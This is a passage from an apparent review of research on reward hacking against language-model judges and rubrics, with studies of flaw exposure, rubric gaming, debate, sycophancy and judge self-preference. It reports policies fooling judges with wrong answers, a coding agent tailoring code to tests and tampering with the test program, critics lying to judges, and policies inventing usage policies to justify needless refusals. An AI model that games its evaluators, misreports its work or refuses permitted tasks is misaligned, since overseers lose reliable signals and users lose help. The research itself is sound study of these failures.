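In Zhou's main experiment, the same model wrote and judged the answers. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used separate judges that did not change during training. The two models being trained, called policies, had 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the judges had 0.6 to 8 billion. The judges saw each grade-school math problem and the proposed solution, but not the correct answer. As a reference evaluation, Wang checked the policies' answers to 200 other problems against the known solutions.

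In one pairing, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters judged the smaller policy. After 150 training steps, the judge accepted 91 percent of the policy's answers to the held-out problems, up from 57 percent, but accuracy on the same problems fell from 33 to 25 percent. Even if the judge accepted every correct answer, it accepted at least 36 percent of the wrong ones at the start and at least 88 percent at the end.

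The table covers the smaller policy with each of its seven judges. The policy's accuracy started at 33 percent in every case. The second column gives the probability, before training, that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing. The last column shows how far the judge's false-positive rate on training answers moved from its starting level toward 100 percent.

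| Judge (billions of parameters) | Discrimination before training | Held-out answers accepted, start → step 150 | Accuracy at step 150 | Depth of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (7) | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% | 0.37 |
| Qwen (3) | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 25% | 0.82 |
| Llama (8) | 0.84 | 60% → 88% | 30% | 0.67 |
| OLMo (7) | 0.83 | 59% → 94% | 21% | 0.85 |
| Llama (3) | 0.76 | 60% → 91% | 11% | 0.83 |
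| OLMo (1) | 0.76 | 62% → 100% | 2% | 0.99 |
| Qwen (1.5) | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 9% | 0.98 |

Training fooled the more discriminating judges less deeply. Across the 12 pairings, the rank correlation between discrimination and depth was −0.69, with a 95 percent interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Within each family, training also fooled the larger judge less deeply. Across families, size predicted depth poorly, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended at depths of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

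Even the best judge did not help the policy learn. None of the 12 pairings raised held-out accuracy by more than 4 points on average at any stage. The value curves here have no clear rising part, unlike those of Gao and colleagues.

When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, as a control, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points. That policy could therefore have learned from this training, and the judges' rewards are the likely reason it did not. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which is not distinguishable from zero, so the lack of improvement in the 57-to-91-percent case may have little to do with the judge. That doubt doesn't apply to the drop to 25 percent, because the control was still at 32 percent after the same number of steps. But the control had only two runs per policy.

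Most of the wrong answers that the judges accepted contained ordinary mistakes. In one, every step was right until the final addition, which was off by ten. In a sample of 220 accepted answers graded as wrong, 127 had set the problem up wrongly, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread a quantity. The accepted wrong answers were usually shorter than the rejected ones, so extra length does not explain why the judges accepted them.

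Someone who watched only the training figures could have missed the problem, because the accuracy of the policy's training answers rose in 11 of the 12 pairings. In the four of these that Wang examined, most of the rise came from the policy's random samples becoming more like its single most likely answer, which was no more likely to be correct than before.

Twelve pairings are too few to show why some judges are harder to fool. This might depend on how much better the judge is than the policy, and not on the judge alone. In two comparisons that Wang had chosen in advance, the policy fooled the judge sooner in the pairing with the larger gap in ability, which counts against this explanation. But the statistical analysis could not separate the two explanations, and the pairings share judges and policies, so they are not 12 independent tests. Each pairing had two to four runs, all on one kind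 of problem with one prompt. The judges gave one-word verdicts, so the results may not hold for judges that reason first or follow a rubric.

### Exposure

Choosing the judge that best separates right answers from wrong ones, as Wang's correlation suggests, can make exploitation easier. Huang and colleagues trained a small judge to be more accurate, and it did better than the original on a test set but was easier to exploit when used as the reward for a policy with 7 billion parameters. A test set consists mostly of ordinary answers, while training can lead a policy to strange ones that the test never included. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports a related result from graders with deliberately planted errors. The graders' false-positive rates at the start of training could not alone explain whether training was merely delayed, stopped improving or collapsed.

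Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose that a flaw matters only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. They define a flaw's exposure as

exposure = answers per training step × share of answers with the flaw × share of those the judge accepts.

This is the expected number of rewards per step from the flaw at the start of training. Suppose a policy writes 250 answers per step and an audit finds three flaws.

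| Flaw | Share of the policy's answers | Share the judge accepts | Exposure (rewards per step) | Steps to earn 400 rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 90% | 2.25 | 178 |
| B | 4% | 50% | 5 | 80 |
| C | 6% | 10% | 1.5 | 267 |

Flaw B has the highest exposure, so if a flaw takes hold after about 400 rewards, B will do so first. An auditor who tested only the judge would worry most about A instead, and one who looked only at the policy's answers would worry about C. The last column assumes a constant rate, but in practice a flaw becomes more common as it earns rewards, so it should take hold sooner than the column shows.

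### Testing the prediction

Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on math problems. Their judges had an easier task than Wang's because they saw the correct answer and only had to say whether the policy's answer matched it. The flaws involved 14 kinds of answer with no real mathematics, such as gibberish or a bare assertion of being right, which earlier research had shown some judges accept.

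The untrained policy almost never produced such answers, so the researchers seeded the flaws by including examples in a short round of training before the reinforcement learning. Each flaw made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the examples. The researchers rotated these shares among the flaws across three versions of the policy, so a flaw that a judge readily accepted was rare in one version and more common in another. The main experiment had 36 runs with seven judges, and each run lasted 300 steps with 256 answers per step. A flaw counted as exploited once the share of test answers in which it fooled the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

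In all 12 runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure, which is the judge's rate of accepting a flaw multiplied by the policy's rate of producing it. That flaw had the highest acceptance rate in 6 runs and the highest production rate in 2. In 5 runs, it had neither. Doubling a flaw's exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation, which also fit the theory.

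The 12 runs started from only three versions of the policy, so they provide less evidence than 12 separate tests would. Acceptance alone also did nearly as well as exposure at the broader task of separating exploited flaws from unexploited ones. In the 24 runs used for this test, exposure ranked the exploited flaw above the unexploited one in 97 percent of pairs, and acceptance did so in 94 percent.

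Further runs with predictions recorded in advance give stronger support. In six of them, the researchers seeded only two flaws, one that the policy produced more often and one that the judge accepted more often. Exposure correctly predicted which flaw would be exploited first in all six. This was the more common flaw in four runs and the more accepted one in two. In four other runs, the researchers blocked one flaw with a rule, and exposure predicted the first exploited flaw correctly in three. So blocking a known flaw may just lead the policy to exploit the next one, though it also delayed exploitation by 10 and 20 steps in two runs where the blocked flaw had originally been exploited first.

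Exposure predicts only which flaw spreads first. Suppose a judge accepts flaw B half the time, and B has spread to nearly all of the policy's answers. The average answer now has about a 50 percent chance of reward. An answer with flaw A has a 90 percent chance, so training favors A if the policy still produces it occasionally. Lyu and colleagues saw a second flaw take hold in six runs, and each time the judge accepted it more readily than the first.

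### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

The researchers ran 12 matched pairs of runs, with one run in each pair on hard problems and the other on easy ones. At the start, the policy solved the hard problems once or twice in eight attempts and the easy ones five to seven times. It learned to exploit a flaw in the judge in seven of the 12 runs on hard problems and in none of the runs on easy ones.

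The training method helps explain this. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards in the group vary. A flawed answer scores about 2.5 if it is the only one of eight that the judge accepts, but only about 0.5 if it is one of six accepted. On easy problems, the flawed answer also competes with many correct ones. If the judge accepts the flaw half the time and ordinary answers two-thirds of the time, the flaw earns less reward on average, so training tends to discourage it.

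In the actual runs, a flaw that the judge accepted pushed the policy about 2.6 times as strongly on hard problems as on easy ones. The two sets of problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not account for the whole difference. But the finding agrees with Zhou's, in which a policy that solved most problems had little to gain from false approval.

### What happens without seeding

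When Lyu and colleagues did not seed any flaws, they saw no exploitation within 300 steps. Only 19 of the original policy's 174,760 sampled answers contained any of the 14 flaws. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, the flaws' exposure would have been less than 0.03 rewards per step, about one-seventieth of the lowest exposure of any flaw that spread first in a run. The experiment therefore shows which flaw spreads first once a policy already produces several, but not how often policies come to produce them.

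Models sometimes learn to exploit a judge without being seeded with flaws, as the policy that exploited Huang and colleagues' judge did. That policy was larger than the other one and trained on different data with a different setup, so the two results do not conflict.

Wang's policies had no seeded flaws either, and seeding was hardly necessary because ordinary wrong answers were already common. In the pairing whose acceptance rose from 57 to 91 percent, about three-quarters of the policy's early training answers were wrong, and the judge accepted roughly a quarter of a sample of wrong answers taken before training. From the beginning, therefore, about one answer in five was wrong but accepted by the judge. An audit for the 14 flaws would have missed these answers, because any answer that shows real mathematical work counts as an honest attempt.

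## Whether stronger judges and written rubrics stop the exploitation

Wang's judges gave a one-word verdict on each answer as a whole. For open-ended questions, such as requests for medical advice, developers often give the judge a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria that it checks one by one. The reward is then

reward = weight of the criteria the judge credits / weight of all criteria.

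Suppose a parent asks about a young baby's fever, and one criterion requires the answer to say that the baby needs to see a doctor the same day. A judge that credits an answer for mentioning doctors only in passing has misapplied the criterion, and a better judge could avoid that mistake. But if an answer meets every criterion and also recommends a dangerous dose of medicine, which no criterion covers, even a judge that applied the rubric perfectly would give it full marks.

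### The same rubrics with a weak and a strong judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured these two failures separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science questions. Each question had its own rubric. The reward came from either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies applied the same rubrics to provide a reference evaluation. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of criteria in medicine and 76 percent in science. The strong judge agreed on 92 percent in both.

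Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the judge credited now but not at the previous check, and calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

Part of the rise could occur because, as a policy runs out of real improvements, mistaken credits make up a larger share of new credits even if their number stays the same. But the policy trained with the weak judge also got worse on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, where its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge kept improving until the end of training. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion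 parameters, exploited the weak judge at about the same rate as the small one. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each policy only once, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs.

They also used a language model to help sort about 53,000 wrongly awarded credits by cause. In 36 percent, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35 percent, it credited something the answer never stated, and in 29 percent it accepted something related to the requirement but not the same. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of the three causes were nearly identical for both and hardly changed during training.

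Few developers can afford a panel of frontier models at every check, so the researchers propose a warning sign that needs no judge. The policy writes answers given the rubric, and the researchers measure how much less probable the same answers are without it. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. Within each run, this measure tracked the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of the score's peak. It could help a developer decide when to stop training, but it cannot detect what the rubric omits.

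### What the rubrics left out

The panel members also compared the strong judge's medical policy with the untrained model. They preferred the trained policy's answer on 86 percent of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78 percent when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.1 points but lowered conciseness by 2.9, relevance by 1.1 and factual correctness by 0.9. The gain on HealthBench is compatible with these results, because HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics.

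Mahmoud and colleagues trace the problem to what the rubrics reward. About 90 percent of the weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9 percent to avoiding errors and other faults. Training raised the share of content criteria that the answers met from 28 to 43 percent, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 52 to 50 percent. Answers became longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones. A rubric writer can list facts that a good answer mentions, but not every falsehood that a bad one might add. This evidence is correlational, since the researchers did not train a policy on rubrics with more penalties.

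*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the exploitation of rubrics to adding up scores on separate criteria, which lets a policy make up for missing the crucial criterion by meeting several easy ones. The study trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical rubrics and scored it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria for each question, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on criteria, agreed on by physicians, about whether the answer handles the situation well. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only "My baby has a fever," the trained policy wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both appropriateness criteria, one of which was that the answer should not bury the advice to see a doctor.

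The proposed remedy, ProRubric, puts the criteria into groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Suppose a rubric for a medical emergency has ten equally weighted criteria, with four on recognizing the emergency and getting help, three on what to ask the patient, and three on care while waiting. Answer A meets the first seven and one of the last three. Answer B never says to call an ambulance, which is one of the first four criteria, but meets the other nine. B wins by 9 points to 8 if the criteria are added up individually, but A wins by 7 to 6 if they are grouped.

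Each group also has a failure clause, which withholds the credit if the answer does something harmful, such as delaying urgent care. The table shows results for several ways of turning the same medical criteria into a reward.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Criteria added up, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
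| Criteria grouped, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric (grouped, reworded, failure clauses) | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Adding up points seems to cause part of the damage, because grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Making the answers shorter recovered almost none. But even ProRubric left the policy far below the untrained model. One reason is that the groups' points are still added up. If the emergency group in the example had only two criteria and the other groups four each, answer B would win again, by 8 points to 6.

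The results do not rule out Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. Failure clauses penalize faults that the original criteria did not mention, and Mahmoud and colleagues describe this kind of gap. The all-or-nothing rule may not be essential, since a judge that read the whole list and gave one overall score did about as well. That method lets the judge decide how much weight to give each item, as the pay committee at Bennett, Strang and Farris did with its partners' figures.

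A simpler method beat all of these on appropriateness. Training the model to imitate example answers released with the rubrics, without reinforcement learning, raised appropriateness to 66.3. However, imitation lowered the model's scores on separate science and medical exams by 5 to 6 points, and it requires good example answers.

Models judging without a rubric can disagree too much to serve as a reliable reference. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two models compare, without a rubric, answers from the untrained model and from the policy trained on the sum of rubric criteria. In medicine, they preferred the untrained model in 66 and 94 percent of pairs. In science, one preferred it in 1 percent of pairs and the other in 90 percent. The evidence that rubric training made answers worse is therefore stronger in medicine than in science.

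Developers can also look for omissions in a rubric before training. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes answers that meet every criterion but have a serious defect. For example, a rubric for a question about France's capital might require only that the answer name Paris, and give full marks to an answer that places Paris in Asia. If a separate check confirms the defect, another step revises the rubric to catch it. Policies trained on the revised rubrics got the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons. The method finds only defects that the models involved can generate and detect, and a policy in training may produce others.

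### Judges that reason before scoring

A developer might also let the judge reason at length before it gives a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, with a large model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the reference judge. They used its scores to train smaller judges, some that scored answers immediately and others that reasoned first. The smaller judges then supplied the reward for three policies.

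The reference scores of policies trained with judges that scored immediately eventually collapsed, although most of these policies were getting top marks from their own judges. Using larger judges of this type only delayed the collapse. Reference scores kept rising for policies trained with reasoning judges that had learned from the reference judge's reasoning.

When the researchers read the answers, they found that the policies had achieved this apparent success by learning to produce outputs that misled the reference judge too. Outputs from one small policy also misled a different judge on a public benchmark, where they won about 90 percent of creative-writing comparisons against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Repeated changes to the reference judge's instructions did not solve the problem.

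A reference evaluation can therefore fail even if it never supplies the reward. In this experiment, the training judges had learned from the reference judge, so they probably shared some of its weaknesses. The benchmark's judge was also misled, even though it had no such link. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel with members from three companies and checked its verdicts against those of human experts, but it could still have similar weaknesses.

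### Why a static test is not enough

Before training the policies, Liu and colleagues tested how well each small judge agreed with the reference judge on a fixed set of answers. A score of 100 on the scale below means perfect agreement.

| Judge (billions of parameters) | Agreement | Policies' scores from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| Scores immediately (14) | 87.8 | collapsed |
| Scores immediately, with rubrics (14) | 89.7 | collapsed |
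| Reasons, learned from the reference judge's reasoning (4) | 85.9 | high, but misleading |
| Reasons, learned from the reference judge's reasoning (8) | 89.3 | high, but misleading |
| Reasons, trained only on the reference judge's scores (4) | 85.1 | collapsed |
| Reasons, trained only on the reference judge's scores (8) | 86.0 | collapsed |

Agreement did not predict what happened in training. The judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, but the policies trained with it still collapsed. Two of the 4-billion-parameter judges differed by less than a point in agreement, yet their policies ended up with very different scores.

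Training can produce answers that a test set hardly covers, as with Huang and colleagues' judge, which did better on a test set but was easier to exploit. Suppose a judge is right about 1,900 of 2,000 test answers, or 95 percent, and two of its 100 mistakes involve a rare kind of bad answer that it always accepts. Correcting both would raise its score only to 95.1 percent, so the test barely reveals the flaw. If training makes that kind of answer 80 percent of the policy's output, the judge will be right at most 20 percent of the time.

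A judge may also do well on a test because developers tuned it to that test. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge of code quality that exactly matched the reference scores 80 percent of the time on the 15 code directories used to tune it, but 52 percent of the time on the full set of 54.

### Randomly dropping criteria

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, try to make a fixed rubric harder to exploit by leaving a random share of its criteria out of the reward at each training step. All answers to the same question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. A trick that satisfies only one criterion earns no reward when that criterion is left out, much as an employee's effort to please one supervisor can be wasted when the employee doesn't know who the evaluator will be.

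However, dropping criteria does not make a trick less rewarding on average. With ten equal criteria, a trick that satisfies one of them adds a tenth to the reward. If the developer drops half of the criteria, then half of the time the trick adds a fifth and otherwise it adds nothing, so the average is still a tenth. Yang and colleagues suggest that the extra noise slows broad improvement less than it slows the learning of tricks that depend on one criterion. They present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

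In their results, dropping rubric criteria appears to slow exploitation without stopping it. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with a weak judge and used a stronger judge as the reference. On science questions, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 with the full rubric, and 16.4 points with about half of the criteria dropped. Between steps 400 and 600, dropping half raised the average reference score by 7 points in science and 2 in medicine. The largest gain in medicine was 3 points, for a smaller policy.

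The peaks hardly changed, so a developer who could stop training at the right moment would gain little. Dropping about 60 percent of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of a good answer. Each setup had only one run.

Randomly dropping criteria works less well when some are duplicates. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50 percent chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a block, which further improved the reference scores for both subjects and every policy size.

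### Training with a critic

In debate training, a second player, the critic, looks for mistakes in each answer and tries to convince the judge it is wrong. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on competition-style math problems. One policy played both solver and critic, and a weaker model judged without seeing the correct answers. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and if six votes favored the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

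Without a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 percent and then declined while the reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. Rewarding correct answers directly brought accuracy to 77.3 percent, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap. Preventing the decline is more useful than raising the peak, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

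Slower training may explain some of that stability. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate for debate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so exploitation may have needed more steps to appear. They did find that the critic had to learn alongside the solver, since preliminary runs with a fixed critic were no better than training without one.

The critic can exploit the judge as well. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they leave less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think critics will exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which the solver became more accurate while the critic increasingly misled the judge with false criticisms.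 They attribute the different results mainly to the easier problems in that experiment, which its model had nearly mastered before training, but the two experiments also used different models.

In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they can tolerate a critic that exaggerates or lies because only the solver's first answer matters once training ends. But the same model plays both solver and critic, so the deployed model has also practiced misleading a judge. The experiment did not test whether this practice affects its other behavior.

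Debate also requires a judge that can use criticism. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. The study did not train a policy on the debate results. In a test by Kenton and colleagues, a critic trained with the correct answers learned to recognize wrong solutions but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. Value judgments may be harder still for debate, since they have no answer key and persuasive arguments about them are harder to check.

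### Fixed checks beside the judge

Wahi argues that fixed checks should have authority over the judge. The evidence comes from systems that repeatedly rewrite a model's instructions and keep the versions that score better, without changing the model. In one case, new instructions made a model use the judge's preferred vocabulary. The judge then accepted 80 percent of the model's explanations, up from 23 percent, though the model had become no more precise at finding defects.

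Improving the judge's instructions did little to bring its scores closer to the reference scores. The code-quality judge initially matched the reference scores 46 percent of the time. After each of four rewrites of its scoring rules and procedure, it matched them 43 to 46 percent of the time. Requiring it to give reasons before the score raised the figure to 52 percent. People supplied only 15 of the 54 reference scores, and a model calibrated to those 15 supplied the rest.

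In Wahi's design, a proposed change must pass mechanical checks before the judge reviews it, and the judge cannot overrule a rejection. The checks limit the number of edits, scan for instructions to read files, and confirm that the output format still works. If the judge approves the change, the system reruns its tests and reverses the change if the pass rate has dropped.

Wahi also recommends planting test cases that no honest answer can pass, so that a perfect score is a sign of cheating. One test set contained such a case by accident. Models that had found a stored answer key scored 100 percent on the set, but only 68 percent without access to the key.

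Over about 50 rounds of changes, the system recorded 13 rejections or reversals. In six of these, the judge had approved a change that then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 89 to 33 percent. These figures show that the judge's approval was unreliable, but they come from single runs on small test sets, most with fewer than 20 cases. On tasks with free-form answers, a language-model judge also decides whether each case passes, so rerunning the tests is not a fully independent check.

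Another of the 13 was a change that deleted a judge's entire rubric. The judge stopped producing usable ratings, and the scoring program filled in a 3 out of 5 for each missing one. Those 3s were closer to the reference scores than the judge's real ratings had been, so the system promoted the change. By Wahi's account, only a human audit caught it. The fixed rule for missing ratings had become a loophole, as pay formulas often do. A fixed check also covers only what someone can specify exactly. A program can verify that a recommended dose is within a listed range, but not that the advice suits the patient.

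## How far the comparison between supervisors and judges holds

The comparison between a supervisor who sets a bonus and a language-model judge that scores a policy rests on four premises:

1. A formula leaves a gap between the measure and the goal.
2. A judge narrows that gap by seeing what the formula misses.
3. The judge makes errors too, and those it scores can exploit them.
4. Pressure to score well moves to whichever gap is cheapest to exploit.

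If all four premises hold, adding judgment to a formula helps for a while, and then gaming reappears in a new form. Evidence from both workplaces and machine learning supports each premise, but each has exceptions.

### The gap a formula leaves

Software tests leave a gap between what is rewarded and what is wanted, much as the Sears commission did. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reviews attempts by a coding agent, a model that solves programming tasks by running commands and editing files. The tests checked only the finished program. In 30 percent of attempts the agent tailored its code to tests it could see, and in 4 percent it retrieved an existing solution.

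Some loopholes are easy to close because the goal can be defined exactly. Renaming the trains removed the loophole in Helff and colleagues' logic puzzles, where a program can check whether a rule is correct. Sears could not fix its commission plan in the same way, because it had no exact definition of a necessary repair.

### What a judge adds

The Qwen Team supplemented the tests with a judge and a monitor. The judge, which could explore the whole software project, screened out training tasks with unclear instructions or tests that did not match them. The monitor checked how the agent reached its answers. With both in place, the share of tasks that the agent passed by cheating fell from 28.6 to 0.6 percent, and the share it passed honestly rose from 40.2 to 60.5 percent. If both figures are shares of all tasks, the total pass rate fell from about 69 to 61 percent, so anyone who looked only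 at the tests would have thought the agent had got worse. The figures do not separate the judge's effect from the monitor's.

Supervisors don't always use what they see. In the Pakistani schools, evaluation by managers avoided the harsher classrooms that came with test-based pay, but supervisors at the bank gave no extra weight to the nonfinancial measures that best predicted financial results.

Even an accurate judge may teach a model little. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know." An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. They also had the untrained models answer each question 32 times and abstain where the answers agreed least. Models graded in training by the answer key or a much stronger model did about as well on new questions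 as this rule. The grader's knowledge added only about one corrected answer per hundred questions.

Yue and Vance's explanation is that a reward can only select among answers the model already produces, and the grader is absent when a new question arrives. A supervisor can also explain to a mechanic what was wrong with a repair, so he may learn more from her than from the size of his bonus.

### Which errors a policy learns

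People can exploit an evaluator's errors only if those errors follow a pattern. In the experiments of Yue and Vance, mistakes about single answers barely carried over to new questions. On training questions, a judge was 34 percentage points more likely than other judges to reward wrong answers from the model it had trained. On new questions, the difference was 3 points.

A judge's mistake about a whole kind of question did spread to other questions of that kind. One judge, set to accept answers only at high confidence, rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. Correct answers to those questions therefore received an average reward of about 0.08, compared with 0.5 for "I don't know." After training, the Llama model declined to name 98 percent of the 187 other former-state capitals it could name before. With the words "I don't know" blocked,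 it correctly named 94 percent of the capitals it had declined to name.

To confirm the cause, they set a grader's verdicts on the 12 training answers by hand and changed nothing else. Llama refused questions about 5 percent of the other capitals when the grader accepted all 12 answers and 90 percent when it rejected them all.

The judge's error was a distortion, but the model responded by dropping useful work that the judge undervalued, not by gaming. A Pakistani teacher might similarly stop letting students talk because managers tended to mark teachers down for it. Llama also refused most of the former-state capitals that its judge would have accepted.

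Other policies exploit the judge blatantly. The most successful ones in the experiment by Liu and colleagues refused the user's request, invented a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and added an assessment calling the refusal appropriate. The judges scored these responses highly, whereas a clerk who tried the same thing would probably fool a supervisor at most once.

### Where the pressure goes next

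Workers weigh effort against risk when they look for a gap to exploit. In the Punjab experiment, agricultural advisers showed signs of gaming only the figure they reported entirely themselves.

The easiest gap for a policy to exploit is the one that earns the most rewards early in training. Lyu and colleagues showed that this need not be the judge's weakest point. In their main experiment, a flaw took hold after it had earned between 234 and 804 rewards.

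The coding agent's record also fits the premise. The Qwen Team had already removed some shortcuts, for example by deleting later changes from each project's history. Of the seven kinds of suspicious behavior that remained, only the two that involved looking for a solution elsewhere had above-average pass rates. The agent passed 72 percent of the time when it retrieved an existing solution and 41 percent when it tampered with the testing program, compared with 60 percent overall. Retrieval may have been the best shortcut left, but the agent may also have tampered mostly when it was already failing.

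*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) describes a general pattern in which each fix leads to gaming of something nobody monitors, and compares it to financial firms moving business to wherever regulation is lightest. But models do not always switch to a different exploit after a patch. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) simulated rules for areas such as drug patents and credit cards, and patched the loopholes models found. The models often adapted the same exploit to the wording of the patch, because the patch had not fixed the underlying mechanism.

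A patch is sometimes enough to stop the gaming. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent that learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex code, which led a language-model judge to accept wrong ones. After adding a general check on style, the researchers saw no further hacking in follow-up experiments. The fourth premise is therefore a tendency, and it depends on what other gaps are within reach and how long the pressure lasts.

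### Conformity and sycophancy

Sycophancy in language models resembles the conformity of yes-men. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions.

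A reward model's small preference for agreement can have a large effect on the model it trains. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20 percent of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer one point above every correction. In the idealized training that Shapira and colleagues analyze, each unit of optimization pressure multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7, so one unit raises agreement to 40 percent and two units raise it to 65 percent.

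Where the reward model favored corrections, stronger optimization made agreement less common. Prendergast's remedy for yes-men, weaker incentives, would therefore reduce sycophancy on some questions and increase it on others. Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the reward for agreeing answers just enough to keep training from making them more common, which in the example means by one point. This requires a detector of agreement, which the policy might learn to fool.

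The cause also differs from that in the yes-men model, where a boss rewards agreement because he has no better evidence of good work. Here correct answers exist, but the people whose preferences train the reward model may find agreement more pleasant or share the user's mistake. A closer human parallel is Robin and colleagues' experiment, in which payers rewarded opinions like their own even though they could see quiz scores.

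### Favoritism and self-preference

A judge may also favor its own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 medical questions from practicing physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing which model wrote each one. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did. All eight judges showed this bias, which ranged from 0.32 to 2.94 positions. The most biased, GPT-5.6 Sol, ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the others ranked them at about 4.7.

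Comparing judges' ranks for the same answer avoids the common mistake of treating a model's preference for its own answers as proof of bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model that always prefers its own answers to a much weaker model's may be right. But the comparison cannot show which judges were right about an answer. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their physician review of the answers, and a model that values a certain kind of answer will probably both write and reward it.

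The bias did not depend on judges knowing which model had written each answer, and revealing the names reduced it by 0.09 positions. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite for a task in which models made selections and there was no correct answer. Self-preference disappeared when judges did not know whose selection they were scoring. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labeling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. The medical answers showed far more of each model's style than these selections did, which may explain why hiding the names did not remove the bias there.

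If style causes self-preference, a policy may be able to gain an advantage by learning to write like its judge. Training could then turn a bias toward one author into a flaw that any policy can exploit. Favoritism toward a supervisor's relatives is different because other employees can't learn to be related to the supervisor.

### Distortions that do not carry over

Leniency and compression are often harmless in a judge that gives graded scores, because the common training method rescales the scores within each group of answers. If the judge added 15 points to every score or halved the differences between scores, the policy would learn the same thing, as long as no score reached the top of the scale.

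Leniency matters again when one choice has a fixed reward. In Yue and Vance's experiments, a lenient judge made guessing more attractive than saying "I don't know." Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions after training with this judge, and 11 after training with the answer key.

A firm can save money by reneging on a bonus. This has no clear counterpart in a frozen judge, one that does not change during training, because the judge saves nothing by giving a low score and the training program applies the reward automatically.

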